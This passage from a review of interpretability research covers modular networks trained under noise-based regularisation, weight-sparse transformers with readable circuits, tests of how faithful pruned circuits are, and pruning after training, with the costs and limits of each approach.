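Modules can also form when training doesn't explicitly reward clusters. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, by Qian, Liang and Fiete, uses a task with obvious parts. A perceptron receives four numbers and has to return four, each a different function of just one input. The simplest solution has four separate pathways, but a network can also mix the inputs and separate them later.

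Qian and colleagues added noise to every hidden neuron. As mentioned earlier, modular connections developed only when the noise grew with the neuron's activation $h$. Its variance was proportional to $|h|^\alpha$, with an $\alpha$ of 0 (constant noise), 1 or 2. To explain the result, the team calculated how much the noise adds to the squared error of a network with one hidden layer:

$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_j |h_j|^\alpha \sum_k w_{kj}^2$$

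Here $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise and $w_{kj}$ is the weight from hidden neuron $j$ to output $k$. If $\alpha$ is 0, this is ordinary L2 regularisation of the outgoing weights. If $\alpha$ is 2, a neuron adds a lot of error only when it is both active and strongly connected.

The earlier network for wheels and fur shows how this can discourage mixing. It stores $x_1 + x_2$ in one neuron and $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ in the other, where the constant keeps the second value from being negative. A network that stores $\sqrt{2}\,x_1$ and $\sqrt{2}\,x_2$ in separate neurons can compute the same outputs.

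The squared weights add up to 8 in both networks, so L2 regularisation doesn't favour either. But if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\alpha = 2$, the noise adds $4.67\sigma^2$ to the mixed network's error and $2.67\sigma^2$ to the other's. The difference comes from the constant, which keeps the second neuron active even when the picture shows neither wheels nor fur.

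The same pathways formed when the team then turned the formula into a penalty and applied it to every layer without adding noise. When the task required combining two of the inputs before applying the functions, the network combined them in its first layer and kept the pathways separate in the later layers. When the task required combining the results afterwards, the network combined them only in the last layer.

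Tanh networks became less modular than ReLU networks, which fits Saha and colleagues' finding that tanh networks spread two tasks over the same neurons. Dropout also produced modular connections when it switched off 5 percent of neurons at a time. This makes it more likely that dropout had the same effect in Filan's perceptrons, although the networks were trained on very different tasks.

Stronger noise made the networks more modular but less accurate. The method also needs a lot of data. If one function takes $m$ examples to learn, the number needed to find $D$ independent functions is roughly proportional to $D m^D$. When $m$ is 5, the formula gives 2,500 examples for four functions and more than three million for eight.

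The researchers also claim that modular connectivity promotes compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, but they tested this on a network with modules built in from the start. The network processed two inputs in separate blocks before combining them, and had to learn a bell-shaped function. The training examples only paired inputs of the same sign. The network usually did almost as well on inputs with opposite signs, while fully connected networks did much worse. In two or three runs out of 20, the modular network learned a different function that fit the training examples but failed on the rest.

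The blocks in this network were easy to understand. Each computed the square of its input, up to scaling and a constant, as the formula for a bell curve would suggest. But the researchers had chosen a task with two such parts and given each part its own block. For networks that became modular during training, they showed only that the penalty, which they had derived from the goal of noise resistance, made the networks more resistant to noise.

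### Weight-sparse transformers

In the OpenAI study *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to make language models interpretable by giving each neuron only a few connections. They trained small transformers on Python code. After every update, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, gradually keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 remained. They also limited the activations so that about a quarter were non-zero.

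They then isolated a circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. They trained a mask to select which nodes to keep, and fixed every other node at its average activation. A node is a neuron, a channel in an attention head, or a place where a component reads from or writes to the residual stream. They looked for the smallest circuit that reached a task loss of 0.15.

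At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those of a dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Switching off only the nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the sparse model relied on them.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and nine connections. In the first perceptron layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

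A person can follow every step, but the circuit isn't a module in Filan's sense. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues also selected circuits that looked simple, and interpreting each one by hand took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

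The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Making a model sparser made it easier to interpret but less capable. Making it larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights improved both, but the team couldn't keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey from November, lists the size limit and the extra computation as remaining problems.

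### Testing the sparse circuits

A small circuit can perform a task without showing how the full model does it. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. He then tested the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "when" after a woman's name and "is" after a man's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had never learned this rule. The circuit for the real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about ten nodes.

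Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori extracted circuits using only sentences with a man and a woman. The full model also handled sentences with two people of the same gender, choosing the correct pronoun 81 percent of the time. Many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong one, so they must have used a shortcut that the full model didn't rely on.

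Drori set unused nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues fixed them at their averages. He thinks averages might have given more faithful but larger circuits. His results are therefore a reason to doubt the pruning method, but they do not show that sparse training fails.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights, which avoided the need to choose tasks. They removed a weight, found the words where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. For one weight, the affected words clustered around speech verbs such as "called" and "shouted".

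To test a rule, they removed the weight, then restored it only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75 percent of the damage from removing the weight, while restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25 percent. The rule also couldn't apply to more than half of the text. Of the non-zero weights they sampled from Gao and colleagues' sparse model, 15 percent had rules that reliably passed on new text. In the cleanest comparison, between two story models with the same design, 9.6 percent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 percent in the dense one.

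These results suggest that sparse training makes individual weights more readable, although most still failed the test. A rule for when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does. Dense models are at some disadvantage because the test works best on weights with large effects, which dense models rarely have. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that sparse models also did better when they compared only weights with similar effects.

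### Pruning after training

Pruning a finished model takes much less compute than training a sparse one, but it seems to help less. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of the weights from a vision transformer and trained it further to recover accuracy. Accuracy ended up a few points below the original at 70 percent and about 20 points below at 90 percent. To measure clustering, Zhang subtracted each perceptron block's n-cut from the average n-cut of its shuffled copies. The gap rose from 0.27 in the original model to 0.54 at 70 percent pruning and 1.03 at 90 percent, so pruning made the weights more modular.

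Zhang then looked for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that reproduced the model's decisions about each of 100 classes. In the original model, a circuit contained 15 percent of the nodes on average. In the pruned models, the average was 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points higher, and circuits for different classes shared at least as many nodes, relative to their size, as in the original. The pruned models' circuits contained three to nine times fewer weights, but only because pruning had removed weights throughout the model.

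This is the clearest case of weights becoming more modular while the computation became no simpler. It also raises the question of how much of the 16-fold reduction in Gao and colleagues' models comes from counting connections, since sparse training leaves fewer to count. But Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two of his three tasks, so the counting method can't explain the whole difference. Sparse training may help more than pruning because the model learns its computation under the limit on connections, rather than having the limit imposed afterward.

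### From specially trained networks to ordinary ones

Specially trained networks can be useful even if nobody deploys them, as long as ordinary networks compute in similar ways. Golechha and colleagues found that their clustered transformer for adding numbers represents the numbers with nearly the same pattern of frequencies as an ordinary transformer does. This suggests that both use the same algorithm and that the clusters only changed where the calculation happens.

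Gao and colleagues found a stronger sign that sparse and dense models may share a mechanism. They studied a circuit in a sparse model that tracks whether a list of brackets is nested. The circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the text so far, so they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The full sparse model and dense models of similar capability all made this mistake. The dense models might also average the signal, although a different mechanism could fail on long lists too.

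Gao and colleagues also tried to link the two kinds of model by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that convert each model's activations into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to carry the change over to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

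These were two hand-picked examples in a four-layer model. The training also made the sparse model imitate the dense one, so the bridges show that a readable sparse model can help control a dense one, but not that the dense model has the same circuits.

Sparse training may be less necessary than it seems. Arora and colleagues found a verb-agreement circuit of only about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, although nobody trained that model to be sparse. However, they did not require those neurons to have few connections, so tracing how they work together could still be much harder than in a weight-sparse model.
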